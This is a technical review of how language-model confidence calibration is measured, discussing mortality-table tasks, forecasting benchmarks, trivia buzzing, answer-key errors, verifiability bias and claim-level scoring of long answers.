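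The true probability comes from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. For each sex, the tables list the chance $q_i$ that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person of current age $a$, a guess $k$ and a radius $r$, the chance that the guess is close enough is

$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i, \qquad S_i=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and ages below $a$ add nothing to the sum. Suppose a woman is 90 and has a 20% chance of dying at each age from then on. A guess of 91 with a radius of 1 covers ages 90, 91 and 92, so its chance of success is 20% + 16% + 12.8%, or about 49%. A model that reports 80% confidence in this guess is 31 points overconfident. A guess of 95 has only a 20% chance of success, but a model that makes it and reports 20% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

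The tables also give the best possible guess for each item, which would be right 56.8% of the time on average. Michael and colleagues define an item's difficulty as one minus the probability that this guess is right. They tested five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six ordinary chat models. Both groups guessed almost as well as possible, so the differences in calibration come almost entirely from their confidence.

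| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

At the narrowest radius, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of success. At a radius of 20 years, they were underconfident, with a stated confidence of 80.5% and a true chance of success of 92.0%. This is the hard-easy effect within a single subject, with difficulty calculated from the life tables rather than from the models' answers.

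The last row of the table shows how much a model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. A model that always makes the best guess and never changes its confidence has a value of 1, because its overconfidence rises by exactly as much as the difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged 80%, had almost no relation to difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had a value of 0.053. Rounding also limits how closely confidence can follow the true probability. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their reports, and the reasoning models in 61%.

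All eleven models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so the results apply to an older generation. They also don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the groups differ in other ways, such as model size and age.

Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to search the written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of memorisation in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and 50% of those from o3, but in none from Claude Haiku 3 or GPT-4o. The three models with the most such evidence also had the lowest ECEs. On answers without any evidence of memorisation, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. The three models with the lowest overall ECEs had at most 45 such answers each. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692, with an ECE of 0.037, which is better evidence that a model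 can be well calibrated without quoting the tables.

The "true" probability also depends on the choice of mortality table. The researchers used death rates from 2022, but a person who is 25 now will face the death rates of future decades. A model that allows for medical progress could lose marks for a sensible forecast. A designer can avoid this by stating in the question that the 2022 rates apply.

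### The same models on other question sets

LifeEval was one of six question sets in this study. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning that they filed their plan in advance. They had planned to score each LifeEval guess as inside or outside the range, but instead used the probability from the tables. The table below gives unweighted averages of the published results for the eleven models.

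| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True/false trivia | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Age at death | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | −12 |

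The study's overall gap of 9 points between confidence (88%) and accuracy (79%) depends on how much each set counts. If all six sets counted equally, confidence would be 80% and accuracy 73%. On the two easiest sets, every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was underconfident.

The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models got at least 95% of the puzzles right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. OpenAI's o3 was 15 points underconfident, while Llama 3.1 8B was 55 points overconfident. The same puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others, so a designer can only label them hard relative to a particular model. On LifeEval, by contrast, the highest possible chance of success is the same for every model.

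For HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, so 52% is the share of supplied answers that were correct, and the gap shows that models were overconfident in those answers. The researchers also kept only questions for which every model gave a usable reply, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which may have removed some cases in which a model recognised its own uncertainty.

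### Clues that get easier

Difficulty can also change within a single item. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 243 trivia questions, each made of at least five sentences of clues that gradually become easier. One question about Van Gogh's self-portraits starts with an artist who used a relative's genetic material to clone a body part, and ends with a Dutch artist's portraits of himself with a bandaged ear. The probability of success is not known, but the evaluator can track how a model's confidence changes as the clues become easier and compare it with people's confidence.

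Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B) played live matches in which a moderator read the clues aloud until a team pressed a buzzer to interrupt and answer. On the Van Gogh question, GPT-4o buzzed early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points, while a human team waited for more clues and won 10. The best quarter of the human teams buzzed correctly at more than twice the rate of the best model, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers much more often than people did.

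Knowledge alone doesn't explain the difference. For most of each question, the top models guessed more accurately than three quarters of the people. Sung and colleagues also had fifteen players answer after every clue and say whether they would buzz. When their current guess was right, the players were more than 50% likely to buzz on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. The players were also usually less likely than the models to buzz when their guess was wrong, so their confidence discriminated better between right and wrong guesses.

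The design probably exaggerates the models' disadvantage, though. The writers saw GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence and revised the clues until it failed on all but the last one or two. The researchers also encouraged clues that led it to a confident wrong answer, so the questions were selected for poor discrimination as well as for errors. They used older, easier questions to set the confidence level at which each model buzzed, which may have made the models buzz too early on the harder ones. The human players were experienced at trivia competitions, where judging when to buzz is part of the skill.

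Sung and colleagues summarise a model's performance on each question with a measure called CalScore:

$$\text{CalScore}=1-r\big(\text{mean over clues of }(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t\big)$$

At clue $t$, $g_t$ is 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, $c_t$ is the model's confidence, and $h_t$ measures how often human teams had already buzzed correctly. The function $r$ rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and lower scores are better. The factor $1-h_t$ gives more weight to early clues, when people don't yet know the answer and a confident error is more likely to mislead them.

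A model can improve its expected CalScore by misstating its confidence. If a guess has a 70% chance of being right, the expected value of $g_t c_t$ is $0.7c_t-0.3c_t$, or $0.4c_t$, which is highest when the stated confidence is 100%. CalScore mixes calibration with accuracy and can rank models differently from ECE. With stated confidence, GPT-4 had a slightly better CalScore than GPT-4o (0.588 against 0.604), but GPT-4o had the better ECE (0.224 against 0.259).

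### Questions about future events

Nobody knows the answers to questions about the future at the time of the test, so a question writer can't choose questions for their surprising answers, and a model can't have memorised the outcomes. But each event happens only once, so its true probability remains unknown even after the outcome is known. The evaluator again has to compare the model's confidence with outcomes over many questions.

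KalshiBench takes its questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) drew 300 yes/no questions at random from those that closed after 1 October 2025 and asked five models to answer them. He reports ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, which used extended reasoning, and concludes that more reasoning made calibration worse.

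The wording of the prompt probably explains much of that difference. It asked for an answer and then for the probability that the answer was "yes", but it also told models that when they were 70% confident they should be correct about 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave only one number below 50, so it was most likely reporting confidence in its own answer. Nel scored the numbers as probabilities of "yes", so a confident and correct "no" counted as a large error. For GPT-5.2 above 90% confidence, he reports an accuracy of 33.7% and an error rate of 27.7%, which are compatible only if the 33.7% is the share of events that happened.

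Nel also published each model's average confidence in its own answer, which largely avoids the problem.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer | Gap (points) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 | 0.297 |

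All five models still look overconfident, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out. With 300 questions, the standard error of accuracy is about 2.7 points, so chance could explain the gap for Claude Opus 4.5. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities as Claude would still have an expected ECE of about 0.06 because the bins are small. A designer can prevent the confusion by writing a prompt that asks only for the probability of the event, then deriving the answer from that number.

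ForecastBench is larger and adds new questions regularly. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The human forecasts date from 2024, and according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the latest models had answered none of the same questions as the original human sample, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares people and models on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that its professional forecasters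 beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

These results measure the overall quality of the probabilities, not calibration alone. A model can also score well by copying someone else's probability. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for market questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by repeating it. Always reporting 50% earns 50 points, while copying the price earns about 71. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68 with the price and 52 without it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of comparisons.

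Prediction market prices are fairly well calibrated. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.037 for them. A model that copies these prices can therefore look well calibrated without estimating any probabilities itself. A calibration benchmark should withhold the price, or report the score from copying it beside each model's result.

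### Slow answers, shared outcomes and a narrow choice of events

Forecasting questions take time to resolve. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, and KalshiBench's 300 questions all resolved within 46 days. Questions about the next decade would resolve only after the models under test were obsolete. Resolved questions also become much less useful because later models may have been trained on the outcomes, so the benchmark constantly needs new ones.

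Outcomes can also depend on each other. If one party does unexpectedly well on election night, forecasts for many races may be wrong together. When questions come in groups of $m$ and a model's errors within each group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of questions is roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 300 questions fall into groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the effective sample size is only 81, and the standard error of accuracy rises from 2.7 to about 5.1 percentage points. Nel allowed at most two questions from any one series, but different series can still depend on the same event.

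*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) shows why testing on one tournament can be misleading. Four models forecast 104 matches, and all were underconfident in the result they thought most likely, with ECEs from 0.068 to 0.116. But favourites at that World Cup won more often than the betting odds implied, so the same models might have looked overconfident in a year with more upsets. Evaluators can check for this by measuring the calibration of the odds on the same matches.

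Markets also list a narrow range of events, because they need questions with clear results that people want to bet on. Sports, politics and entertainment made up 62% of the KalshiBench sample, while economics had four questions and science and technology had one. ForecastBench asks only yes/no questions, and Dominus found that half of its market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Such questions produce few forecasting errors, so *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports separate results for 104 questions with prices between 30% and 70%, chosen before the outcomes were known. Markets also rarely cover conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about 2025 in which models did significantly worse on conditional questions.

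### Uncertainty about the world and about one's own knowledge

Statisticians call uncertainty about chance events aleatoric and uncertainty due to missing knowledge epistemic. Nobody can know when a particular 25-year-old will die, for example, so even a perfectly informed forecaster would have to give any predicted date a probability below 100%. A model that is unsure whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more people, however, is missing a known fact.

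The right confidence in a given LifeEval guess is the same for every model and can be worked out from facts about mortality, whereas the right confidence in a trivia answer depends on how reliable the particular model is. A model could therefore do well on LifeEval because it has learned demography, yet be poor at predicting when its trivia answers are wrong.

The study by Michael and colleagues tested the same models on every question set, and its results provide evidence for this objection. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.025 on LifeEval, but on true/false trivia it was 99% confident and 85% accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.040 on LifeEval, but on the logic puzzles it was 81% confident and 42% accurate. Across all eleven models, the correlation between ECE on LifeEval and ECE on the trivia is only about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

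In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven model versions gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The probabilities showed no consistent bias. The confidence ratings did not work as probabilities of being right, though they distinguished somewhat between better and worse forecasts. The result a model rated most likely occurred 73% of the time in the highest-confidence group and 50% in the lowest.

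A model can misjudge its own abilities badly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open mathematical conjectures and estimated its chance of solving each one. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine of the 87 problems (10.3%). The estimates still helped to rank the problems (AUROC 0.71). The result covers one model in one field, and research mathematics is much harder than recalling a fact.

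Many questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. A model forecasting a vote in parliament may be unsure both how members will vote and whether it remembers the rules correctly. Even LifeEval requires some knowledge of death rates. With forecasting questions, it is usually unclear how much of the outcome is unpredictable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, so low accuracy on sports questions may be a poor measure of what a model knows.

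Failure on LifeEval is therefore more informative than success. A model that reports the same confidence for a 1-year range as for a 20-year range has trouble turning even obvious uncertainty into a number, so there is little reason to trust its numbers when the difficulty is harder to see. Passing shows that a model can use the confidence scale when it has the relevant facts. A designer still needs questions with settled answers that the model sometimes gets wrong, to test whether its confidence falls when its memory or reasoning is unreliable.

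## The bias towards claims that are easy to check

Most questions with settled answers ask for a name, a date or a number, but people also ask language models to explain, summarise and advise. If a designer chooses questions because their answers are easy to check, the results may not hold for the rest of what a model writes, a distortion called verifiability bias.

The argument for worrying about this bias has three premises. An evaluator can't score an answer without an answer key. Claims whose answer keys are undisputed and easy to produce differ in kind from most of the claims that models make. A model that is well calibrated on one kind of claim may be badly calibrated on another. If all three are true, a good score on checkable claims may be a poor guide to how far users can trust the model's confidence in ordinary use.

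The need for an answer key is the least controversial of these. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all use a record of which answers were right. LifeEval needed no record of outcomes because life tables supplied the probabilities, but few subjects have anything similar. Tests of whether a model's answers are consistent with each other need no key, but they measure something more limited than calibration.

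### What SimpleQA's rules select

SimpleQA, for example, explicitly required each question to have a single, indisputable answer. Writers couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask for the city or the company. The answer also couldn't change over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season.

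A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched and the second person agreed that the answer was indisputable and would not change. The two people's sources also had to come from at least two web domains.

Wei and colleagues report that these rules produced a set of answers that is 32.8% dates, 24.1% people, 15.3% numbers and 9.9% places. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The next most common source, with 410 questions, is fandom.com, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans.

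These rules exclude many ordinary requests, including causal explanations (why a bank failed), summaries of evidence (whether a diet works), practical advice (whether to repair an old car) and judgements of quality (which of two essays is better). Two competent people would word their answers to such questions differently and might weigh the evidence differently. The rules also exclude long answers, because these are rarely right or wrong as a whole.

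A benchmark that starts from what users want to know still favors claims that are easy to check if the designer then applies similar rules. For one part of its benchmark, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) collected questions that reflected the interests of many users. It then kept only those with stable answers that Wikipedia explicitly supported, and dropped those that were easy for models.

Still, the difference between checkable claims and ordinary ones is smaller for single sentences than for whole answers. A biography of a minor politician can't be checked the way a SimpleQA answer can, but most of its sentences contain dates, places and offices that someone could look up. The difference is largest for explanations, advice and judgements, where looking up each fact would still leave the main claim unchecked.

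The rules may also affect calibration directly. A fact that several websites report the same way probably appears more often in a model's training data than one they report differently, so the model is more likely to have learned it. This would make models look better on SimpleQA than on disputed or poorly documented facts. SimpleQA's difficulty filter has the opposite effect, and nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

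### Whether calibration carries over

Calibration varies widely even among questions with answer keys, as Michael and colleagues found with their six question sets. Discrimination varies too. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models and 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 in each of six subject groups. One model had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied and professional questions, and 0.485 on natural science. This may be one of the most extreme cases among the 33 models, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. If the model got 90% of the science questions right, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 would be about 0.06.

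Other differences may come from grading. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.046 on TriviaQA and 0.386 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. But it also reports that the model's error rate on TruthfulQA, averaged over every possible cut-off for withholding its least confident answers, was only 0.1%, so the grader marked almost every answer as right. The large ECE must then come from underconfidence, and it is hard to believe that such a small model was right so often on these questions.

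Researchers can also test transfer by fitting a correction on one set of questions and applying it to another. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* did this with corrections to the confidence that models express in words. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, a correction learned from SQuAD 2.0 itself reduced a version of ECE by 0.137. A correction learned from MMLU reduced it by only 0.066, while one learned from TruthfulQA reduced it by 0.149. Transfer can therefore work well between some question sets and poorly between others.

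A filter trained on one set of questions can also fail on another set that looks similar. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component on TriviaQA questions to decide which of a model's answers to show. It showed answers to 30.9% of new TriviaQA questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler filter, and 14.5% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23.0%. They then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. Under a scoring rule that penalised errors, it did worse there than a system that never answers.

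A model's ranking of its answers by confidence seems to transfer to new subjects better than the confidence values themselves. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) tested confidence methods developed for mathematics on factual questions. Agreement across repeated samples still had an AUROC of 0.739, but its ECE rose to 0.322. Even the ranking doesn't always transfer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to predict success from a model's internal activity and found no consistent benefit when moving between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

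All of these comparisons are between sets of checkable questions, because nobody can calculate an ECE for claims without an answer key. They show that good calibration on one set is weak evidence of good calibration on another, but not whether models are more or less overconfident when they explain a cause or give advice. Anyone who assumes that the SimpleQA result applies to advice, or that calibration on advice must be worse, is extrapolating.

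### From short answers to long ones

Wei and colleagues call it an open question whether models that answer short questions accurately also write accurate long answers. This question is easier to study than questions about advice or causes, because the same fact can appear in a short answer and a long one.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models 3,000 factual questions, both individually and in longer requests that each combined five questions on the same topic. Nearly all the models were more accurate when the questions came one at a time. In the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

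Each model's short and long answers were either both right or both wrong on about 73% to 78% of the facts. If a model were right 40% of the time in each format and the two results were unrelated, this figure would be 52%. Short answers therefore predict whether long ones will be right, but not well enough to replace them. All the models had at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

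The researchers measured accuracy but not confidence. If a model was well calibrated on the first fact and kept the same confidence for the fifth, it would be 21 points overconfident on the fifth. But if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy, it would stay calibrated.

They also found that accuracy rose to 57% after four right answers in a row and fell to 24% after three wrong ones, and they suggest that errors lead to further errors. But a run of right answers may just mean that the topic is well known, since half the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also found that longer responses were less accurate, but that earlier errors had only a weak and short-lived effect.

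*UNCLE* (2025) comes closer to testing confidence. It pairs short and long questions about the same details and records whether a model expresses certainty or uncertainty about each detail. Models often expressed certainty in one format and uncertainty in the other. Training on short answers also transferred very unevenly to long ones. After this training, Llama 3 expressed uncertainty about 43.5% of the details in its long answers, while Mistral did so for only 0.6%.

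The largest study of calibration in long answers checked only the final answer in each response, which avoided the problem of checking the rest. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from 12 models to science and mathematics questions, all of which had a multiple-choice or numerical key. The average length ranged from 286 tokens (words or parts of words) on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

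Stated confidence had no visible relation to accuracy in the ordinary chat models, though it did somewhat better in some reasoning models. Agreement across ten repeated responses remained well calibrated, even on long answers to hard questions. For multiple-choice questions, however, agreement was measured on whether a single option was right. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would show complete agreement across its responses and be right 75% of the time. A model that is well calibrated on these judgements may therefore not be well calibrated on complete answers.

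In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to a single answer letter. ECE was much higher on mathematics and graduate-level science than on factual recall. The ordinary chat models replied with just one letter, so this comparison is about the kind of question rather than the length of the answer. The harder sets may also have produced more overconfidence simply because accuracy was lower.

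Müller and colleagues found stated confidence to be of little use, but Dai and Wang had found it informative in newer commercial models on short questions. The two studies differ in their models, questions and form of answer, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from answer length. A direct test would ask the same models about the same facts in short and long answers and measure confidence the same way in both.

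### The case for a clean answer key

Designers have a good reason to prefer questions that are easy to check. If the key is wrong, the evaluator counts a right answer as an error, and a well-calibrated model looks overconfident. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the keys is wrong and a model's true accuracy is $a$. If its wrong answers never happen to match a wrong key, its measured accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-\varepsilon)$$

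| True accuracy | Measured with 3% of keys wrong | Measured with 10% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.0% | 89.1% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 81.0% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 45.0% |

If 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that gives 99% confidence to answers that are right 99% of the time will have a measured error rate of 4% instead of 1%, and will look 3 points overconfident. The effect is largest at high confidence, where capable models give most of their answers, so the benchmark can't show whether a model deserves 99% confidence or only 96%.

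Faulty keys also lower AUROC. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and has a true AUROC of 0.85, 3% faulty keys turn 27 of its right answers into apparent errors. These 27 typically have the same confidence as the other right answers, so comparing them with those answers gives an AUROC of about 0.5. The measured value is the weighted average:

$$\frac{100\times 0.85 + 27\times 0.5}{127}\approx 0.78$$

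If a model gave 400 right answers and 600 wrong ones, the same error rate in the key would lower AUROC only to about 0.84. As models improve, a benchmark therefore needs an answer key with fewer errors to measure their discrimination equally well.

The 3% figure is Wei and colleagues' estimate for SimpleQA. They asked a third person to answer 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong. Of these, 15 were right, and the third person was at fault in another 13. The remaining 28, or about 3% of the sample, exposed problems with the questions. Some were ambiguous, such as a question about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. On others, reputable sources disagreed, for instance about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. The true rate may be higher, because a third person who consults the same websites may repeat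 the same mistake.

Adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions a model fails, can raise the share of questions with faulty answer keys, because a right answer is marked wrong when the key is faulty. Suppose 30 of 1,000 draft questions have faulty keys and a model gets 80% of the other 970 right. The filter keeps all 30 faulty questions but only 194 sound ones, so the share with faulty keys rises from 3% to 13%. A designer who filters by model results should therefore check the keys again afterwards.

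### Cleaning the key and the grading

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a checked version of SimpleQA, reduced to 1,000 questions. It omits many near-duplicates, including most of SimpleQA's 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, because a model's errors on these are probably correlated. It also includes only one question per source page and balances answer types and topics.

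Haas and colleagues removed 145 (12%) of the 1,218 questions left after these steps because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. This is well above the 3% estimate, but the two figures aren't comparable. When choosing which duplicates to keep, they had favoured questions that three leading models all answered wrongly, which may have raised the share of questions with faulty answer keys. They also removed numerical questions whenever sources differed by more than 5%, even if the original answer was right.

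SimpleQA's score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions a model attempts. Removing conflicting sources and accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 58.4%, with no change in the model. Removing questions that all the leading models got right then lowered it to 55.6%.

The grader can make mistakes even when the key is perfect. Language models now do most of this grading. Wei and colleagues disagreed with their model grader on only two of 300 responses, but in the comparison of short and long answers, the grader agreed with a human on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. A disagreement rate of 5% to 8% could distort the results more than SimpleQA's faulty keys do.

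To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times and read those whose grades varied most. The grader had trouble with approximate numbers, partial refusals, claims that the information didn't exist, and right answers that came with extra information. SimpleQA's original instructions required numbers to match to the last significant figure, but SimpleQA Verified states the acceptable range, so any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022 counts as right.

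A grader can also reject an answer for being less specific than the answer key. A model that is unsure of a painter's exact date of birth could give only the year, which is more likely to be right. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) built a system that makes claims less specific until they are likely enough to be true. They had to change the grading because many automatic measures would reject such answers. A benchmark that requires the full date can't measure this way of handling uncertainty.

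SimpleQA Verified has a more accurate answer key than the original SimpleQA, but it still tests short facts. Haas and colleagues found that only 3.7% of its questions require reasoning and 7.3% require several steps. The better key makes results for short facts more accurate, but it doesn't make them more relevant to explanations or advice.

Checkable questions are still the best way to detect bad calibration. If a model is often 95% confident in dates that are wrong, mistakes in the answer key explain only a small part of the error, and users have little reason to trust the model's confidence on harder claims. A good result is weaker evidence of good calibration overall, because the model may do worse on claims the benchmark leaves out.

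### Splitting long answers into claims

Benchmarks can go beyond short questions by dividing a long answer into single claims and scoring each one. *LitCab* (2023) extracts the claims from an answer, finds the words that express each one, and measures the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to those words. GPT-4 then judges whether passages retrieved from other sources support the claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) simplifies this by training the model to list its own claims, so no separate program has to extract them.

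*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) applied claim-level scoring to seven models. The table shows the ECE of three of them under two measures of confidence. For self-rating, the model rated its confidence in each claim from 0 to 10. For agreement, the researchers counted how many additional responses supported the claim.

| Model | Measure | Biographies | LongFact (selected topics) | WildHallu (topics from user chats) |
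|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Self-rating | 0.268 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3 8B | Agreement | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| Mistral 7B | Self-rating | 0.445 | 0.100 | 0.197 |
| Mistral 7B | Agreement | 0.137 | 0.084 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2 7B | Self-rating | 0.415 | 0.035 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2 7B | Agreement | 0.109 | 0.063 | 0.095 |

With self-ratings, ECE was four to twelve times as high on biographies as on LongFact, although all three sets require long answers. The biographies include obscure people, so lower accuracy probably explains much of the difference. Agreement gave more stable results across the three sets but was not always better.

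The same study found that models generally looked worse calibrated on single claims than on whole responses. Averaging explains part of this difference, because overconfidence on some claims in a response can cancel out underconfidence on others. Scoring single claims reveals these errors, but a higher ECE on single claims is not evidence that long answers are worse calibrated than short ones.

Splitting also gives trivial claims the same weight as important ones. In trials by Müller and colleagues, extraction often produced tens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant claims per answer. For example, an answer might contain 40 trivial claims, each given 99% confidence, and ten important claims, each given 90%. If all the trivial claims are right but only six of the important ones are, ECE is 0.068 over all 50 claims and 0.30 over the important ones alone. A designer can reduce this problem by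 having people mark the claims that matter to the question and reporting calibration on those claims separately.

Evaluators also lose some claims when they split an answer. If they drop every claim that a search can't settle, verifiability bias returns at the level of single claims. For example, an account of a bank failure might contain ten correct dates and figures and still name the wrong cause, and checking the dates and figures wouldn't show much about whether the cause is right.

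### Expert panels and later outcomes

Claims about causes or the weight of evidence need people who know the subject. If three experts each judge a claim correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=0.972$$

The 2.8% error rate is close to that of SimpleQA's answer key. But experts who trained in the same tradition or read the same review article may share an error, and then a majority is not much more reliable than one person. The same problem affects panels of language models. In a check by Müller and colleagues, three models agreed on 97.7% of 10,000 judgements, which suggests that the grading is stable but doesn't prove that it is correct.

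Müller and colleagues avoided questions that need a human or model judge because they could not have separated the judge's errors from the tested model's miscalibration. A designer can at least estimate the judges' reliability by giving some of the claims to a second, independent panel. If the two panels disagree on 10% of the claims, the benchmark can't support conclusions about a 3-point gap. Claims on which experts genuinely disagree need a different kind of answer key.

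For some claims, the correct answer becomes known only later. Forecasting questions work this way, and a designer could use the same method for questions such as whether a published result will replicate or a proposed repair will fix a fault. Advice is harder to check because people see only the outcome of the choice they make. If a patient follows a model's advice and recovers, nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

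### Coherence between related answers

Another option is to check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) asked six models how many species belong to various groups of birds. A genus is part of a family, and a family is part of an order, so a genus can't contain more species than its family. The models answered in separate sessions, so they couldn't refer to their earlier answers.

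Only two answers clearly broke this rule, both from Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Anthropic models tested. Three of the weaker models also sometimes treated a genus and its family as the same size. The test covered only 54 groups, too few to rank the best models. It also compared the answers with a published list of bird species, but taxonomists revise such lists, and the prompt didn't specify which one would be used. The check on nested groups avoids that problem because it needs no list.

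Coherence tests can also measure one kind of miscalibration. Suppose a model gives an average of 70% confidence to a set of claims and, in separate sessions, 60% to their negations. The negations must be clear enough that exactly one statement in each pair is true. Average confidence should then be 50%, but it is 65%, so the model is 15 points overconfident. The evaluator can calculate this without knowing which claims are true.

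Passing a coherence test is much less informative than failing one. A model that gave 90% confidence to every false statement and 10% to every true one would still be coherent. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) measured consistency and calibration separately and found that most models were miscalibrated when describing how likely an event was. GPT-5.4 was the clearest exception, with a calibration score of 0.96, but no model scored above 0.40 on tasks about uncertainty. Coherence tests can therefore reveal some faults in claims that nobody can check, but they can't show that a model is accurate or that it is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

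### Quotas by type of claim

SimpleQA Verified has quotas for topics and types of answer, and ConfidenceBench divides its questions into spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, word lookup and unknowable questions. Quotas like these stop one category from dominating the average, but they don't add explanations or advice. To include those, a designer would need quotas for the kinds of claim that models make in ordinary use. WildHallu partly does this by taking its topics from a million conversations between users and chatbots, although the users may have wanted something other than a factual description of those topics.

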